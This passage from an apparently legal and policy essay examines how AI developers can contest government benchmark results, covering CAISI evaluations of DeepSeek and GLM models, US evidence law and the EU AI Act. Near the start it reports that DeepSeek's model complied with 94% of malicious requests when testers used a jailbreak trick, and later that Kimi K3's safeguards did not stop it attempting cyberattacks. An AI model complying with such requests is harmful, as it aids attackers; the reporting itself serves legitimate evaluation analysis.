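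CAISI also reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI ran the models on local machines instead of using the companies' online services. A company can add filters to its own service, so the 94% may describe the downloaded model better than the service most customers use. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), on a model from a Beijing company, CAISI warned that tests of the developer's own service might give different results, especially on security. That warning would make a complaint about the GLM-5.2 report's presentation hard to sustain.

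The best-known claim about V4 Pro, that it was about eight months behind the leading American models, depends on a statistical method borrowed from school exams. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI fitted these values to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks and converted the abilities to a scale on which every additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each with a margin of 28 points. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by 10^(460 ÷ 400), or about 14, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own benchmarks had put the lag at about two months.

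DeepSeek could object that CAISI gave a margin of error for the ability scores but not for the widely repeated eight-month figure. A single scale also obscures uneven performance. V4 Pro came within three percentage points of GPT-5.5 on all three mathematics tests but scored 32% to GPT-5.5's 71% on a set of hacking challenges, and CAISI estimated the 32% from only some of the tasks. CAISI has a good general defense because it committed to its benchmarks in advance and did not pick them for their results. Even so, NIST's uncertainty policy gives DeepSeek a fair argument for a range, such as six to ten months, if the data support one.

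The GLM-5.2 report shows a problem with private tests. Z.ai had placed its model between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a test of rewriting programs in another language. CAISI built PortBench and keeps the tasks private, so Z.ai can't check the result. CAISI did reproduce two of Z.ai's published scores on public tests, which is a useful check that it had set the model up properly but doesn't verify PortBench.

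CAISI disclosed other limits in the report, which would protect it from some complaints. It said that mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a special prompt from Z.ai, and that its biology test measured how fully a model answered sensitive questions, not whether the answers were right. A complaint about small samples would be stronger. CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 never refused to help on ten tasks that involved building working attacks. That is accurate, but a model that refused a quarter of such requests would still accept ten in a row about 6% of the time.

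### Why these disputes rarely reach a judge

If NIST rejected all these objections, DeepSeek or Z.ai probably could not get a court to review them. In *Salt Institute v. Leavitt* (2006), a salt trade association and the US Chamber of Commerce sued over government statements that eating less salt lowers blood pressure, seeking data from the trial behind those statements. The Fourth Circuit held that the Information Quality Act only orders OMB to write guidelines and gives nobody a legal right to accurate information. The plaintiffs therefore had no legal injury and lacked standing to sue.

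The D.C. Circuit ruled on narrower grounds in *Prime Time v. Vilsack* (2010). The Department of Agriculture had charged a cigar maker its share of a fund for tobacco growers, and the company disputed the data behind the bill. The court held that the department had set the charge by adjudication, meaning a decision about a particular party, and that OMB's guidelines do not cover information limited to such proceedings. It also described the guidelines as "binding", which led some lawyers to hope that another plaintiff might succeed.

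In *Harkonen v. Department of Justice* (2015), a drug company executive convicted of fraud over a press release about a clinical trial asked the Justice Department to correct its own press releases about his conviction. The department refused, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the refusal because the information-quality guidelines exclude press releases. The court therefore did not need to decide whether the Information Quality Act gives anyone an enforceable right.

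The last two courts deferred to the government's reading of a vague statute, which judges have been less free to do since *Loper Bright*. But the Act expressly gives OMB authority to write the guidelines, so a new challenge might well end the same way. Of the three cases, *Prime Time* causes the most difficulty for an AI developer, because an order restricting one named model is a decision about a particular party, and information the agency used only in that proceeding would fall outside the guidelines.

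### Using a rejected request later

A failed request for correction can still be useful if an agency later proposes a rule, because the developer can submit the whole correspondence as a comment. If NIST receives a request about information in a proposed rule during the comment period, it treats the request as a comment and answers it when it issues the final rule.

Suppose NIST publishes the 62% score and the developer asks for a correction because the solutions to 12 tasks had leaked. NIST replies that the report is research and outside the guidelines. A year later, another agency proposes the 60% rule and cites the report, and the developer submits its old request to that agency. The agency must respond to the leak itself, because NIST said only that its guidelines didn't apply, not that the score was sound. If the agency ignores the objection, the developer can raise it in court under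 arbitrary-and-capricious review, which *Salt Institute* does not bar. By then, the score may also have become influential because it is a principal basis for a federal decision.

The tactic carries some risk. NIST answered Bernstein on the merits as well as on scope, and an agency could adopt a similar reply as its own explanation. A developer's weak request may only help the agency prepare its defence.

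### Attempts to strengthen the rules

President Trump's executive order of May 2025, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, requires federal science to be reproducible, transparent and open about error and uncertainty, among other qualities. Agencies must publish the data and models behind influential scientific information, with exceptions that include national security. Each agency head appoints an official to handle alleged violations, and many scientists objected that political appointees could use this power to overrule research they disliked. The order creates no right enforceable in court. Its duty to publish data also covers only "influential" information, so it does little for someone disputing a CAISI report as long as NIST maintains that it produces no such information.

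The *Information Quality Assurance Act of 2025* (H.R. 6329), a U.S. House bill, would go further for regulations by requiring agencies to base rules and guidance on the "best reasonably available" influential evidence that is "fit-for-purpose". The bill does not define "fit-for-purpose", but the phrase is close to Kane's idea that a test can be valid for one use and not for another. Agencies would also have to put the critical factual material behind a rule on the public record and let people comment on it. If a statute barred disclosure, the agency would have to explain why and describe any steps to widen access.

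The bill contains no right to sue, and it would not apply to an order about a single model. The House passed it on February 24, 2026. The Senate does not appear to have voted on it, and it will lapse unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

### Tests that the government does not publish

All these duties apply only when an agency gives information to the public. The guidelines exclude letters to individual companies and information that agencies share only among themselves, so they mostly do not cover the classified benchmarks under Executive Order 14409. If officials announced that a model had crossed the threshold, its developer could try to dispute the announcement but would have to prove an error in a test it had not seen.

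A week after President Trump signed that order in June 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out the order. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, CAISI was expected to keep testing models and sharing the results inside the government. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI policy. On June 30, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to the White House asking it to let CAISI publish again. His office released the letter with *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026).

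CAISI released its assessment of GLM-5.2 on July 17. By late November, NIST's list of publications also included an evaluation of GLM-5.3 and a joint evaluation of Kimi K3 with Britain's AI Security Institute. The joint evaluation found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) therefore overstated the change when it reported in November that the unit "has stopped publishing its research". But all three evaluations were of Chinese models and included American ones only for comparison. The unit has since changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office.

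The White House has been more secretive about its own testing framework for developers. It finalised the framework in August without publishing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that officials then declined to produce key documents. Even if the group obtained them, it could not use the correction procedure to dispute their contents, because the guidelines do not count a reply to a freedom-of-information request as releasing information to the public.

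## When AI evaluation evidence is admissible in court

A judge may keep a disputed score out of a federal trial even if NIST has refused to correct it, because the party that wants to use the score has to show that the method behind it is sound. Under the information-quality guidelines, by contrast, the person who doubts the score has to show what is wrong with it.

Suppose attackers shut down a hospital's network, and the hospital sues an AI developer because it believes the developer's model helped the attackers. The hospital's expert, who tests AI models professionally, plans to tell the jury that the model completed 124 of 200 hacking tasks (62%) and was therefore capable of the attack. The developer asks the judge to exclude her testimony.

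### The judge as gatekeeper

Federal judges used to decide whether to admit expert testimony by asking whether specialists generally accepted the expert's method. This test came from *Frye v. United States*, a 1923 case about a lie detector. It let a judge more or less "count heads", according to the National Academies' *The Admissibility of Expert Testimony* (2025), a chapter in the fourth edition of the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, a guide for federal judges.

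*Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993) gave judges a harder job. Families claimed that Bendectin, a drug for nausea in pregnancy, had caused birth defects. The trial judge excluded their experts, who relied on animal studies, the drug's chemical structure and a reanalysis of earlier studies of patients, because scientists did not generally accept these as ways of proving the cause. The Supreme Court held that general acceptance was no longer the only test. A judge must act as a "gatekeeper" and decide whether scientific testimony is both reliable and relevant. The Court suggested five factors:

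- whether anyone can test the technique, or has tested it;
- whether it has been through peer review and publication;
- its known or potential rate of error;
- whether there are standards that control how people use it;
- how widely the relevant scientists accept it.

Chief Justice Rehnquist complained in dissent that this would turn judges into "amateur scientists".

In *General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997), a man with lung cancer blamed industrial chemicals called PCBs. His experts cited a study in which infant mice had developed a different cancer. Of the four human studies they also cited, two found no statistically significant link, one did not mention PCBs and one involved people also exposed to other carcinogens. The Supreme Court found an "analytical gap" between these studies and the experts' conclusion, with only the experts' own word to connect them. It also held that appeal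 courts should overturn a trial judge's ruling on such evidence only for an abuse of discretion. One judge could therefore admit the hospital's benchmark and another exclude it, and both rulings might stand.

*Kumho Tire Co. v. Carmichael* (1999) extended judges' gatekeeping duty to experts who rely on experience or technical skill instead of science. A tyre expert had blamed a blow-out on a defect after using his own four-part test to rule out under-inflation, even though parts of it pointed to under-inflation. The Court asked whether an expert uses the same "intellectual rigor" in court as specialists do in their ordinary work. Courts can usefully ask the same about an AI evaluator. An evaluator who would write in a safety report that a dangerous ability "cannot be ruled out" should not tell a jury that the model certainly had it.

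Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now incorporates these decisions. The expert must be qualified, her testimony must help the jury and be based on sufficient facts or data, her methods must be reliable, and her opinion must reflect a reliable application of those methods to the case. A December 2023 amendment added that the party offering the testimony must show that it more likely than not meets these requirements. That had been the law since *Daubert*, but many judges had wrongly left it to the jury to weigh doubts about an expert's data or how she applied her method. The amendment's drafters were also worried about experts who claim more than their methods can support.

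The hospital does not have to prove that its expert is right for the testimony to be admitted. If the developer's evaluator used sound methods and reached the opposite conclusion, both can testify and the jury decides between them.

### The five factors applied to a benchmark

Judges usually treat testing as the key factor. The hospital's expert could test whether the 62% reflects skill by giving the model **held-out tasks**, which nobody has published, so they can't have been in its training data. If it completed 62% of the public tasks but only 35% of 100 held-out ones, memorization would be a likely explanation. With 50 held-out tasks, though, a drop from 62% to 54% would mean little, since chance alone produces a gap at least that large about three times in ten. She would also need evidence that the two sets are equally hard, such as how long human specialists take to solve each.

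Peer review is harder to satisfy, because publishing a benchmark's tasks can spoil them. An evaluator can instead publish the protocol, including how she chose and graded the tasks, and let the other side's expert inspect the tasks under a confidentiality order. It also matters when she did the work. When the Supreme Court sent *Daubert* back to the Ninth Circuit, that court gave more weight to research that experts had done independently of any lawsuit. Experts who had worked only for the case needed other objective support, such as a published article or a professional body's policy. A score that the developer recorded before releasing the model would meet this standard more easily than a benchmark the hospital's expert wrote after the attack, though the Ninth Circuit has since said that such work can still be reliable.

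For the error rate, an evaluator can begin with the grader. Suppose a language model graded the 200 attempts, wrongly passing 5% of those that failed and wrongly failing 2% of those that succeeded. A count of 124 then means that about 123 attempts really succeeded, because

(0.98 × 123) + (0.05 × 77) ≈ 124

If the grader wrongly passes 10% of failures, the same count means only about 118 real successes, or 59%. People can measure these rates by checking a sample of the grades, but the sample has to be large, because a grader that passed none of 60 known failures could still have a false-pass rate of nearly 5%.

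Even if the grader made no mistakes, a model could cross the cut-off score by luck, and anyone relying on that score would have to account for that chance too. The most important rate is how often a model with a similar score can break into a real hospital's computer systems. The developer's lawyer will ask for that rate, which is probably unknown.

Maintaining standards and controls mostly means keeping records. In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a New York dispute over a trust, a damages expert had used Microsoft's Copilot chatbot to check his calculations. According to Secretariat's *Statistics Tools Chart A Path For AI Use In Expert Testimony* (2025), he could not recall his exact prompts or explain how Copilot had arrived at its results. The judge asked Copilot his own question on three court computers and got three answers between about $948,000 and $951,000. The differences were tiny, but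 he thought any variation cast doubt on the tool.

If courts applied that reasoning strictly, they would exclude nearly every AI evaluation and many laboratory tests. It is better to measure how much the scores vary. An expert who fixes the prompt, tools, time limit and number of attempts beforehand, then reports scores between 118 and 127 tasks across five runs, is more credible than one who reports a single score of 124.

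The hospital could cite other laboratories' results as evidence of general acceptance. If the developer, a government institute and a university followed the same protocol and scored the model at 60%, 62% and 63%, the developer would struggle to dismiss the result as one person's invention. But the laboratories would all have used the same tasks, so their agreement would be better evidence of repeatability than of construct validity. Some state courts, including New York's, still apply *Frye*, and a new benchmark would be harder to get admitted there. Models improve so quickly that a test may become too easy for them before specialists agree on whether to accept it.

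*Kumho* gives judges wide latitude in choosing which factors to apply, so the hospital's expert need not satisfy all five. A judge would probably object less to the lack of a journal article than to the lack of any check on the grader.

### Whether the score fits the case

Expert evidence must also have what the Supreme Court in *Daubert* called "fit", a valid connection to a question the court has to decide. A benchmark could satisfy every factor but lack fit, and so be of no use to the hospital. The Court gave the example of the phases of the moon, which can help a jury decide whether a night was dark, but not whether somebody acted irrationally that night, unless there is some proven link between the moon and behaviour.

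Kane also judges validity by whether a score supports a particular conclusion, not by whether the test is good in general. Judges treat this question of fit as a separate requirement. In Thomson Reuters's copyright suit against Ross Intelligence, which had built an AI legal research tool, Judge Bibas (2023) listed fit alongside the expert's qualifications and a reliable method.

The same 62% fits some of the questions in the hospital's case much better than others.

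| Question in dispute | Bearing of the 62% score | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developer know before release that the model had hacking skills? | Strong, if the developer had the score by then | Internal messages about the result |
| Could the model have broken into this network? | Some, but less if the test targets had no defences | Trials on a copy of the network |
| Were the product's safeguards adequate? | Little, if the testers had switched them off | Tests of the product that customers used |
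| Did the model make the difference in this attack? | Almost none | The attackers' chat logs, and trials with and without the model |

On the second question, the developer would cite *Joiner*. An expert who reasons from undefended test computers to a defended hospital must bridge the same kind of gap as one who reasons from infant mice to a grown man. She could do so with results showing that models with higher benchmark scores also do better against defended networks. There may also be smaller gaps if the tested model was an earlier version, or had tools and hours of running time that the attackers did not.

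The fourth question resembles one in cases about toxic exposure, where a plaintiff must show both that a substance can cause her disease (general causation) and that it did (specific causation). A benchmark is evidence of general causation at best. In *Stephens v. Union Pacific Railroad* (2019), a man blamed his cancer on asbestos that his father had brought home on his work clothes. The Ninth Circuit upheld judgment for the railroad because neither of the son's experts knew how much asbestos, if any, had reached him or his father. The hospital expert's evidence would have the same gap if she didn't know what the attackers had asked the model to do.

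A controlled trial would help, although its results might disappoint the hospital. Suppose that 10% of moderately skilled attackers can break into a copy of the network without the model and 18% can with it. Of every 18 successes with the model, 10 would have happened anyway, so the chance that the model made the difference is

(18 − 10) ÷ 18 = 44%

That is below the "more likely than not" standard that a civil plaintiff usually has to meet. If the model raised the success rate to 25%, the figure would be 60%. In general, the figure exceeds 50% only if the model more than doubles the success rate. The Ninth Circuit used this arithmetic in 1995 when it ruled against the families in *Daubert*, whose experts could not show that Bendectin more than doubled the risk of birth defects. Other courts have been less strict about doubling. There is some justification for this, because the calculation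 leaves out attacks that would have happened anyway but that the model made faster or more destructive.

The hospital can answer that many judges consider testimony helpful if it improves the jury's understanding to any degree. In *United States v. King* (2018), about a clinic accused of handing out painkillers too freely, the Eighth Circuit allowed a doctor to describe how such clinics differ from ordinary ones, although he could not say for certain that any particular prescription was improper. The hospital's expert could likewise explain what models of this kind can do without claiming that this one carried out the attack. A cautious judge might limit her to that explanation.

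Disputes about fit have already arisen in copyright cases against AI companies. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* contrasts two counts in the litigation between OpenAI and news publishers. OpenAI found 24 verbatim reproductions in 20 million chat logs, about one in 830,000, which is evidence of how often users receive copied text. The publishers counted 10.8 million articles taken, which is evidence of how much the company copied in the first place. Both counts could be accurate, but their value as evidence depends on which of these issues the judge thinks the law is about.

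Tests in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025) showed that Meta's Llama models would not produce more than 50 words of any of the suing authors' books, even with prompts designed to extract memorised text. The authors' best argument was that a flood of machine-written books could hurt sales of the originals, but they lost largely because they offered almost no evidence of lost sales. Judge Chhabria thought that this risk meant AI companies would generally need to pay for the books they train on. But he acknowledged that his view rested on his general understanding of the technology, and wrote that courts "must decide cases based on the evidence presented by the parties".

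### A language model as the grader

A pending case in San Francisco may produce the first substantial ruling on using a language model as a measuring instrument. In *In re Mosaic LLM Litigation*, authors are suing the AI companies Databricks and MosaicML over the use of pirated books. One of the authors' experts used ChatGPT to help test whether the companies' model had memorised their work.

The companies asked the judge to exclude him, arguing that language models are too limited for this purpose and that prompting ChatGPT and "parroting" its outputs does not make someone an expert, according to Mealey's *Witness's Reliance On AI Means He Can't Be An Expert* (2026). The authors replied in August that he was an expert in how such models are trained and used, and that he easily cleared the "low bar" for admissibility, Mealey's *Authors* (2026) reported. They also said that using a language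 model for testing was no reason to exclude his opinion that the companies' model memorises authors' styles and works.

Judge Charles Breyer has not yet ruled. He had planned to hear the dispute on October 30, together with both sides' requests for judgment without a trial. PayAuthors' *Summary judgment hearing in the authors' Books3 suit against Databricks and MosaicML* (2026) reported that the court moved the hearing to December 18, by video only. It will cover motions to exclude two witnesses, Shawn Shan and Mark Seeley. The change of date is the newest entry on *In re Mosaic LLM Litigation*, Chat GPT Is Eating the World's page of posts about the case.

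The authors have the stronger argument about qualifications. A chemist who relies on a machine's reading is still an expert, but she has to know how often the machine is wrong. "Low bar" is an unfortunate phrase for a rule that its drafters amended in 2023 because judges were admitting too much expert evidence. The strength of the expert's method probably depends on what he asked ChatGPT to judge. Ordinary software can find copied passages by comparing text, and anyone can check the matches. Whether a model has absorbed an author's style is a matter of judgement, so the expert would need to show that ChatGPT's judgements agree with those of careful human readers who do not know which passages came from the model. The companies could also object that ChatGPT may have been trained on the same books, which could affect what it recognises.

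Most other rulings have concerned experts who used AI as an assistant. In the 2023 bankruptcy of the cryptocurrency lender Celsius, a judge excluded a 172-page valuation report that an AI system had written in 72 hours. The expert testified that people would have needed more than 1,000 hours to write a comprehensive one. Drug and Device Law Blog's *Who Is the Expert When Expert Witnesses Use AI* (2026) approves of the result and notes that the expert had taken longer to read the report than to generate it. Secretariat also describes a Delaware patent case, *Jackson v. NuVasive* (2025), in which the judge excluded a damages opinion that depended heavily on other companies' data-analysis tools. By contrast, *EDNY Allows Expert's Use of ChatGPT to Confirm Alternative Design* (Cooper, Harmon and Donato, 2025) reports that a federal judge in New York admitted an engineering opinion whose author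 had used ChatGPT to confirm a safer product design.

These decisions are fairly easy to reconcile. An expert may use a chatbot as a second opinion on a conclusion he can defend without it, but he can't let the chatbot do the reasoning and then vouch for it. Using a grading model falls somewhere between the two, because the expert designs the test but relies on the model for each result.

The litigation against OpenAI has offered less guidance so far. In October, Judge Sidney Stein struck a supplemental report by the authors' expert Michael Lasinski and barred the authors from relying on a study of market dilution, the theory that AI-written books take sales from human ones. PayAuthors' *Judge strikes the authors' supplemental expert report* (2026) describes the order as one paragraph long, so it is unlikely to help other judges much in assessing such studies. The public may also see only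 part of the argument over the remaining experts. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein issues stipulated sealing order as briefing for summary judgment commences* (2026) reports that the parties can ask to redact confidential information from their briefs on expert evidence.

### Why agencies don't have to satisfy Daubert

The Federal Rules of Evidence apply to courts, so an agency that adopts the 60% rule does not have to qualify its evaluators as experts or show a judge its grader's error rate before it relies on a score. Even in a formal agency hearing, the Administrative Procedure Act allows any oral or documentary evidence and requires agencies to exclude only what is irrelevant, immaterial or unduly repetitious.

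In *Niam v. Ashcroft* (2004), a Seventh Circuit asylum case, Judge Richard Posner acknowledged that *Daubert* does not, strictly speaking, bind agencies. But he wrote that its "spirit" does apply to them, because junk science has "no more place in administrative proceedings than in judicial ones". This gives a challenger little to enforce, because Posner did not say which of the *Daubert* factors an agency must satisfy, or what should happen if it doesn't.

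In *Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected a Seventh Circuit rule that a government job expert in a disability-benefit case must hand over the data behind her estimates if the claimant asks. The expert in *Biestek* had relied partly on her own confidential surveys and did not produce them. The Court held, six to three, that her testimony could still be enough to support the decision, although a refusal to share data might count against an expert in a particular case. An agency could argue from *Biestek* that it may rely on a private benchmark such as CAISI's PortBench without letting the developer see the tasks. Withholding the tasks would be much riskier for an expert testifying under Rule 702.

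Some lawyers want to go further than Posner. In 2003, Alan Charles Raul and Julie Zampa Dwyer proposed a "regulatory *Daubert*", under which judges reviewing an agency's decision would check whether its science was reliable and relevant, much as they do at trial. They argued that the Administrative Procedure Act already allows this. The proposal would address an odd disparity, in which a hospital suing over one attack must show that its benchmark is sound, while an agency restricting a model nationwide may have to show less. *Daubert* would also give judges fairly familiar questions to use in place of the vaguer demand for a rational relationship.

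Thomas McGarity, a professor of administrative law, replied in the same year that judges applying *Daubert* tend to take an expert's studies one at a time and reject each for its flaws, whereas agency scientists weigh all the evidence together. Justice Stevens had made the same complaint about the majority in *Joiner*. The objection is serious for AI. OpenAI relied on four imperfect tests to rate GPT-6 Astra's knowledge of biology, and a judge could find a good reason to discard each one, even though three of the four supported the same conclusion.

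Agencies also have a different job from juries. Congress often tells them to prevent harm before anyone can prove that it will happen, and they employ specialists who need less protection from bad science than jurors do. Requiring proof of every step could delay a restriction until long after the model's release. On the whole, the objections to a regulatory *Daubert* seem stronger than the case for it, at least for decisions that an agency has to make quickly. *State Farm* and *Columbia Falls* already let a court set aside a decision based on a test that no longer reflects reality. A regulatory *Daubert* would mainly add a duty for the agency to defend its methods before anyone has found a flaw. Even that is doubtful, since a trial judge need not examine expert testimony under Rule 702 unless somebody objects.

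Excluding a score and finding a decision unreasoned are different rulings, and a court can make either one without the other. If a judge excludes the hospital's expert, the jury never hears the 62% score, and the hospital will probably lose unless it has other evidence that the model was capable of the attack. An agency that loses because its explanation was inadequate can usually try again.

If the agency never measured its grader's error rate, a trial judge might exclude the score for that reason. A court reviewing the restriction might still uphold it if nobody had raised the issue and the agency had otherwise explained its decision. Conversely, an agency with an excellent benchmark that any judge would admit at trial would still lose on review if it ignored the developer's letter about leaked tasks. If the government went to court to enforce its restriction and called an evaluator to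 testify about a new test, Rule 702 would apply to her as it does to any other expert witness.

### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 applies to experts, so it may not cover a machine's output that a party offers without one. For example, a police officer who knows only how to operate facial-recognition software might testify that it matched the defendant. To address this, the judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules proposed a new Rule 707 and published it for comment in August 2025. Under the proposal, "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert would have to meet Rule 702's standards if that rule would have applied to a witness giving the same opinion.

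In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, the committee's chair, Judge Furman (2026), called the comments on the proposed rule "mixed, but helpful". A few commenters thought the rule was premature because there was no problem yet to solve. Many others, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, said that parties were already using AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. Some wanted requirements independent of Rule 702, although AI evidence would then face different rules depending on whether an expert presented it. Commenters also disagreed about whether courts should always require an expert to explain AI evidence or could sometimes rely on unbiased validation tests instead.

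The committee redrafted the rule in response. The new version covers "a product of artificial intelligence" and requires the party offering it to establish that it:

- will help the judge or jury;
- is based on sufficient facts or data;
- comes from reliable principles and methods;
- reflects a reliable application of them to the case.

The party offering the evidence would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it, but in "exceptional circumstances" the court could accept other proof. The other side must get reasonable notice.

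Under a draft note, judges should consider whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case, whether its records allow others to reproduce or audit the result, whether independent evaluators have tested it, and whether the opposing party has had enough information about how it works. If nobody can explain how the system reached its answer, the judge should usually exclude that answer, unless an expert can show through validation studies that the system rarely makes mistakes. An evaluator preparing to defend a grading model could use the note as a checklist now, whether or not the rule is adopted.

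On May 7, 2026, the committee decided not to send the new version out for comment. Instead, it chose to have specialists in AI and law examine the draft at its autumn meeting, and to consider then whether any rule was necessary. The report therefore went to the June meeting of the Standing Committee, which oversees changes to the federal court rules, with Rule 707 listed for information only. The redraft would need a new public comment period, so on the usual timetable it would be unlikely to take effect before December 2029.

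Even then, Rule 707 would apply to few evaluation scores. In most trials, an expert will present the score, and Rule 702 already governs the expert's testimony and any grading model the expert relied on, so Rule 707 would not settle the *Mosaic* dispute. The tested model's answers are also products of AI, but they are the behaviour that the test measures, like the wear on a tyre after 16 laps of a Texas road course. Nobody offers them as an expert opinion about hacking.

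The rule would matter if a language model had graded the benchmark and a party tried to present the score without an expert, for example through a technician who had only run the test. The grades would then be decisions by an AI system. It is less clear that the rule would apply if a simple script had checked whether the model retrieved a secret file. The original wording would probably have covered the script as a machine, but the new definition requires a system that makes "predictions, recommendations or decisions", and a judge might well think that a script comparing two strings of text makes none of these.

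A party may also be able to use a published score without calling its own evaluator. The hospital could offer the developer's system card against the developer, because the hearsay rule does not exclude a party's own statements when its opponent offers them. In a civil case, the findings of an official investigation are often admissible as public records unless the other side shows that they are untrustworthy. If a court treated a CAISI evaluation as such a record, the developer would have to show what was wrong with it, much as it would in a request for correction. The developer could still object under Rule 702 that the evaluation is expert opinion, but judges disagree on how far that rule applies to official reports.

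## Challenging test methods and AI classifications in the European Union

In the European Union, too, the burden of proof often falls on the developer. The AI Act presumes that any model trained with enough computation poses "systemic risk", and a company that disagrees has to show that its model is an exception. If the European Commission rejects its arguments, the company can challenge the decision in the EU courts in Luxembourg. Judges there defer to the Commission on technical matters, much as American judges defer to agencies. But in 2018 they struck down an entire regulation because its test did not reflect how people use the product.

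### How a model enters the category

The European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the Act's text as of July 27, 2026, still sets the threshold at 10²⁵ operations. The Act presumes that a model above this threshold has "high impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission can also designate other models, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts.

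The Annex XIII criteria for designation cover a model's reach as well as its benchmark results. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it, so the Commission could in principle designate a model with mediocre scores because of how many businesses can use it.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amended other parts of the Act, did not change these rules. Article 51 also requires the Commission to update the threshold and add benchmarks when necessary, through delegated acts (regulations the Commission makes under powers given by a statute). It does not appear to have adopted any yet. In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) described an internal note in which the Commission prioritized reviewing the computation threshold and listed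 criteria for systemic risk among the items it could postpone. No benchmark score therefore triggers duties in the EU automatically. Scores matter when the Commission designates a model, or when a company argues that its model should not be in the category.

The company that puts a model on the EU market, its "provider", must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. Because companies plan their computation in advance, they may have to notify the Commission before training starts. The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties only since August 2, 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, with extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's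 *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission has also consulted on draft rules for its own testing of models, including how it would choose independent experts, as Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* reports.

### What a rebuttal has to contain

Under Article 52 of the EU AI Act, a provider may send "sufficiently substantiated arguments" with its notification to show that its model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission will treat these arguments. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, but they do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

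The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers its arguments. Those arguments have to be about what the model can do. A provider can't escape the category by pointing to safeguards, such as the model's refusal to help hackers, because in the Commission's view the underlying risk remains and the provider has to keep managing it.

Here the Commission asks for whatever the provider knows about the model's capabilities, including actual or forecast benchmark results. It strongly advises adding details such as the model's architecture, its training data, the tools it is likely to use and how much text it can handle at once. It does not say which benchmarks to use, or how far a model must be behind the leading ones.

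Suppose a provider's model took 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations to train. It completes 41% of the 200 hacking tasks, while the best model on the market completes 85%. The gap is 44 percentage points with a 95% margin of error of about 8, so the model is plainly behind at hacking. If it had completed 78%, the gap would be 7 points with a margin of nearly 8. The provider could not then rule out that the two models were equally good at hacking, and that uncertainty would count against the provider.

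Even the 41% result would prove only that the model is poor at hacking. A model that lags in one field can still lead in another, so a convincing rebuttal would cover all the main abilities that the Commission associates with systemic risk and compare the model with the current leaders under the same conditions. The provider would also need to show that it had tried hard to get the best performance out of the model. Because the provider runs the tests itself and benefits from a low score, the Commission has good reason to suspect that it did not. If the provider notifies before training is complete, it can only extrapolate from smaller models, which is even weaker evidence.

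A provider's advertising can also undermine its rebuttal. DeepSeek, for example, would find it awkward to cite CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag for V4 Pro after its own benchmarks had put the lag at two months. It is also unclear whether an eight-month lag would be enough for a rebuttal to succeed.

If the Commission intends to reject the provider's arguments, it must first send the provider a draft decision and give it access to the file, and it must give reasons for its final decision. If it accepts the arguments, the model leaves the category, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can still designate the model later.

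A provider whose model the Commission has designated under Annex XIII can ask for a reassessment after six months, on the basis of "objective, detailed and new reasons". The provider might argue that newer models have overtaken its own, since the Commission doesn't regard "most advanced" as a fixed level. Article 52 gives no such right to a provider whose model entered the systemic-risk category through the computation presumption. That model could be out of date within two years and still be in the category, unless the Commission agreed to reassess it.

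### The Code of Practice's standards for tests

The guidelines don't specify how good the tests in a rebuttal must be. The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) does set a standard, though for a different purpose. Its safety chapter describes how providers of systemic-risk models can meet their duties, and it requires their evaluations to have three qualities.

| Quality | Meaning in the Code | What it could involve for the 200 tasks |
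|---|---|---|
| Internal validity | Results are accurate in the test setting and free of flaws in method | Enough tasks, repeated runs, a check for leaked answers |
| External validity | Results can stand in for the model's behaviour outside the test | A written account of how the test computers differ from real networks |
| Reproducibility | Others can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions | A rerun by outsiders, or giving the AI Office the code and set-up |

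These were three of the four qualities that Paskov, Berglund and Smith (2024) had proposed for EU evaluations. The fourth was portability.

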